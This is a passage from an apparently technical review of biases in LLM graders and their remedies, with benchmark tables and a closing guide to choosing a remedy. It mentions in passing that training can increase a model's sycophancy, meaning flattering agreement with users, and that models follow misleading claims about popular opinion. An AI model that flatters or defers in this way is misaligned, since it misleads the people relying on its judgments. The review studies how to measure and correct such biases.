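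Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, designed their training to avoid this problem. They trained Qwen3 4B on 4,637 two-option questions and added a false report of popular opinion, such as a claim that 90% of people choose one of the options. The claim pointed to the right answer half the time, so neither always following it nor always opposing it was better than guessing. The reward penalized following the claim to a wrong answer but gave no bonus for agreeing with it when it was right.

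Accuracy with a misleading claim rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. When the researchers trained only on misleading claims, the model learned to treat claims as unreliable. Its choice then stayed the same only 71.2% of the time when a claim pointed to the right answer, down from 90.4%.

The training also made the model less susceptible to irrelevant information, but it did not reduce the model's preference for the first option. Part of the improvement may come from the model answering the questions better overall, since its accuracy without any claim rose from 77.0% to 84.4%. That starting score seems unusually low for the 4-billion-parameter model, because the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 84.3%. Wang and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and leave grading to future work.

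Neither experiment measured misses and false alarms on a labeling task. A grader that has learned to ignore misleading features may still need a new cut-off.

### Prompts and repeated runs

Teams that use commercial models usually can't retrain them. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which shares its title with an earlier paper by Thakur and colleagues, compared ways to improve five graders without training. The graders chose between two answers or declared a tie. The table shows their agreement with human labels on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary user requests, and on 200 from LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. The combined method asks the grader for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, runs the prompt with the answers in both orders, and declares a tie if the two verdicts differ.

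| Grader | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined method | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |

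The combined method clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash on MT-Bench. With it, Flash agreed with people slightly more often than any other setup did, and it cost about $0.001 per comparison, compared with $0.015 for Claude. Llama's gain was less certain, and the other two graders hardly changed.

Running each comparison in both orders, and declaring a tie when the two verdicts disagreed, made every grader worse on LLMBar. One answer in each LLMBar comparison is always better, so a tie is always wrong, whereas MT-Bench includes comparisons that people judged to be ties. The method raises the threshold for choosing a winner, which helps only if the grader was choosing winners too readily.

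These methods did little to reduce the graders' preference for formatted answers. Four of the five graders preferred an answer with Markdown formatting to the same content in plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this preference but left much of it in place. Removing the formatting before grading would be more direct.

### A guarantee about measured biases

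Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee that needs no human labels. They make changes that shouldn't affect the scores, such as reformatting an answer, and measure how much the scores typically move. They then pull all the scores toward a central value and add a small amount of random noise. The result satisfies

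probability that the scores move by more than τ ≤ δ

where the team chooses the tolerance τ and the failure rate δ. In the standard version, the tolerance must be larger than the typical movement times √(2/δ), which is about 14 times the typical movement if δ is 1%. In tests with four graders on 500 difficult questions, the adjusted scores had correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The paper gives the tolerance as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in another, so it is unclear how strict the tests were.

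The guarantee applies to one fixed batch of answers. It covers the biases the team measured and any unknown biases whose effect is no larger, but it does not cover whether the scores are right. As with the stability tests described earlier, a grader that gave every answer the same score, or was equally lenient toward every answer, would easily pass.

The theorem allows the noise to be arbitrarily small, so the guarantee comes from moving the scores closer together. This shrinks real differences between answers as well as biased ones. The method can show how much of a score difference could come from formatting, but it can't correct a shifted threshold.

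### Reading the grader's activations

When a grader's activations contain information that its verdicts don't reflect, a team can train a probe on those activations and use the probe's verdicts instead. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared this with other remedies, giving each method the same 256 human labels. Across six graders and four benchmarks, the probe was right 68.2% of the time, versus 61.7% for a prompt telling the grader to ignore length and position, 60.0% for averaging over both orders, and 56.8% for the original verdicts.

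As in the comparison described earlier, the advantage came almost entirely from benchmarks where answer length strongly predicts the human labels. The researchers suggest checking how well length alone predicts the labels before building a probe. In their tests, a probe was worthwhile when length alone predicted at least 75% of the labels correctly.

On the two benchmarks where length was most predictive, a classifier that used only length was more accurate than the standard probe. A probe could therefore end up mostly measuring length, so a team should test it on pairs of similar length. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this on LLMBar, where the probe remained clearly more accurate than the verdicts.

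Retraining a grader can work better than using a probe if the retraining is done well. In one comparison, training a small set of added weights reached 72.4%, while a probe reached 63.4%. In another, a probe reached 75.3% and a fully retrained 24-billion-parameter grader reached 65.9%, but the researchers had not tuned the retraining.

Probes can also supply labels for training other models. On LLMBar, a model trained with DPO on the grader's own verdicts chose the better answer 46.3% of the time. Training on the probe's labels instead raised this to 78.7%, close to the 82.5% from human labels, although the test had only 80 pairs. On a benchmark where the answers were less misleading, the gain from the probe's labels was under 2 points in one comparison.

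A probe requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial graders. It also learns from a particular kind of text. Probes trained on other graders and applied to a new one improved the new grader's agreement with people by 8 points on LLMBar but slightly reduced it on two other benchmarks.

### A base model or a mixed panel

A base model with a few worked examples in its prompt is worth testing as a grader on a labeled sample. It may avoid some of the overconfidence that post-training usually causes, and a base model supplied useful soft labels for Constitutional AI. But most of the tuned models that Sato and colleagues tested agreed with human ratings better than their base versions did. Base models can also be one-sided, so there is no reason to assume that their thresholds are right.

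A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes, and even then a majority vote doesn't produce a neutral threshold if most of them lean the same way. Suppose the three labelers in *Two Wrongs, No Right* voted on the hate-speech tweets and their errors were independent within each class. The majority would miss only 4% of the hateful tweets but would still flag 44% of the others, so 66% of all the tweets would be labeled hateful. Mistral and Qwen are both strict, so they would outvote the more lenient Zephyr on many harmless tweets.

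In practice, graders' errors are probably not independent. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that activation directions representing a bias in one grader could also shift another grader's scores, which suggests that graders share some biases. The evidence on panels is mixed. Soumik cites one paper in which diverse panels were more reliable and another in which adding perspectives amplified some biases. A team that wants to use a panel should correct each member's threshold first and then measure the error rates of the combined vote.

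### When the labels are a reward signal

Training uses individual labels, so correcting the total doesn't help. But some threshold errors are harmless in training. In self-rewarding training, adding a point to every answer's score doesn't change the preference pairs. Reinforcement learning methods that subtract a group's average reward from each answer's reward also cancel the extra point.

The error matters again if the grader can only pass or fail an answer. If a lenient grader passes all eight attempts at a task, the attempts get the same reward, and the model can't learn which was best. A stricter cut-off would restore some of the differences in reward.

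A bias toward some answers to the same prompt doesn't cancel out. The remedies described earlier address particular cases. BA-DPO estimates a named bias in the votes, an agreement penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy, and repaired reward models no longer favor high confidence regardless of the answer's quality.

Calibrating the grader in advance may not be enough if the developer then chooses which comparisons to label. Suppose a grader overrates long answers about code and underrates long answers in casual conversation by the same amount. The errors cancel in a balanced sample, so the grader seems unbiased. If the developer then collects mostly coding comparisons because they seem more informative, the errors no longer cancel and the labels favor long answers overall.

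In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct for the grader's bias by estimating it together with human preferences. They add a bias term for the grader to the Bradley–Terry model, then select comparisons that are informative about human preferences after allowing for that bias.

In a test on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena with 17 graders, the method reduced regret, which measures how far the resulting choices fell short of the best ones, by 29.1% compared with a method that ignored the bias when selecting comparisons. The choices were among existing answers, so the test doesn't show how much a newly trained language model would improve. The method needs some trusted human labels and a good description of how the grader's bias varies.

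### Choosing a remedy

The numbers of labels in the table are rough guides based on the examples above.

| Use | Fault | Remedy | Human labels needed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Threshold too strict or lenient | New cut-off on scores | A few hundred per class | Low sensitivity remains |
| Measurement | Overconfidence | Temperature scaling | A few hundred | Labels don't change, and confident errors may remain |
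| Measurement | Overconfidence | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | About 3,000 | Untested on yes/no labeling, and may not transfer to other texts |
| Measurement | Wrong total, with stable error rates | Share correction | Several hundred, from both classes | Individual labels stay wrong, and a weak grader gives a wide margin of error |
| Measurement | Wrong total or average | Prediction-powered inference | A random sample from each population | Individual labels stay wrong |
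| Measurement | Scores that change with formatting | Bias-bounded evaluation | None | No protection against inaccurate or uniformly lenient scores |
| Both | Verdicts that don't use available information | Probe on the activations | About 250 or more | May rely on length or fail on other texts |
| Both | Different errors from different graders | Mixed panel | Enough to measure the panel's error rates | Shared biases remain |
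| Reward signal | Pass mark too lenient | Stricter cut-off | A few hundred per class | Biases between answers to the same prompt remain |
| Reward signal | Preference for known features | Training on examples of the bias | Thousands of existing preference pairs | The grader may learn to penalize the features |
| Reward signal | Bias that varies between comparisons | Joint estimation of preferences and bias | A trusted sample, plus past human and model labels | Depends on describing the bias correctly |
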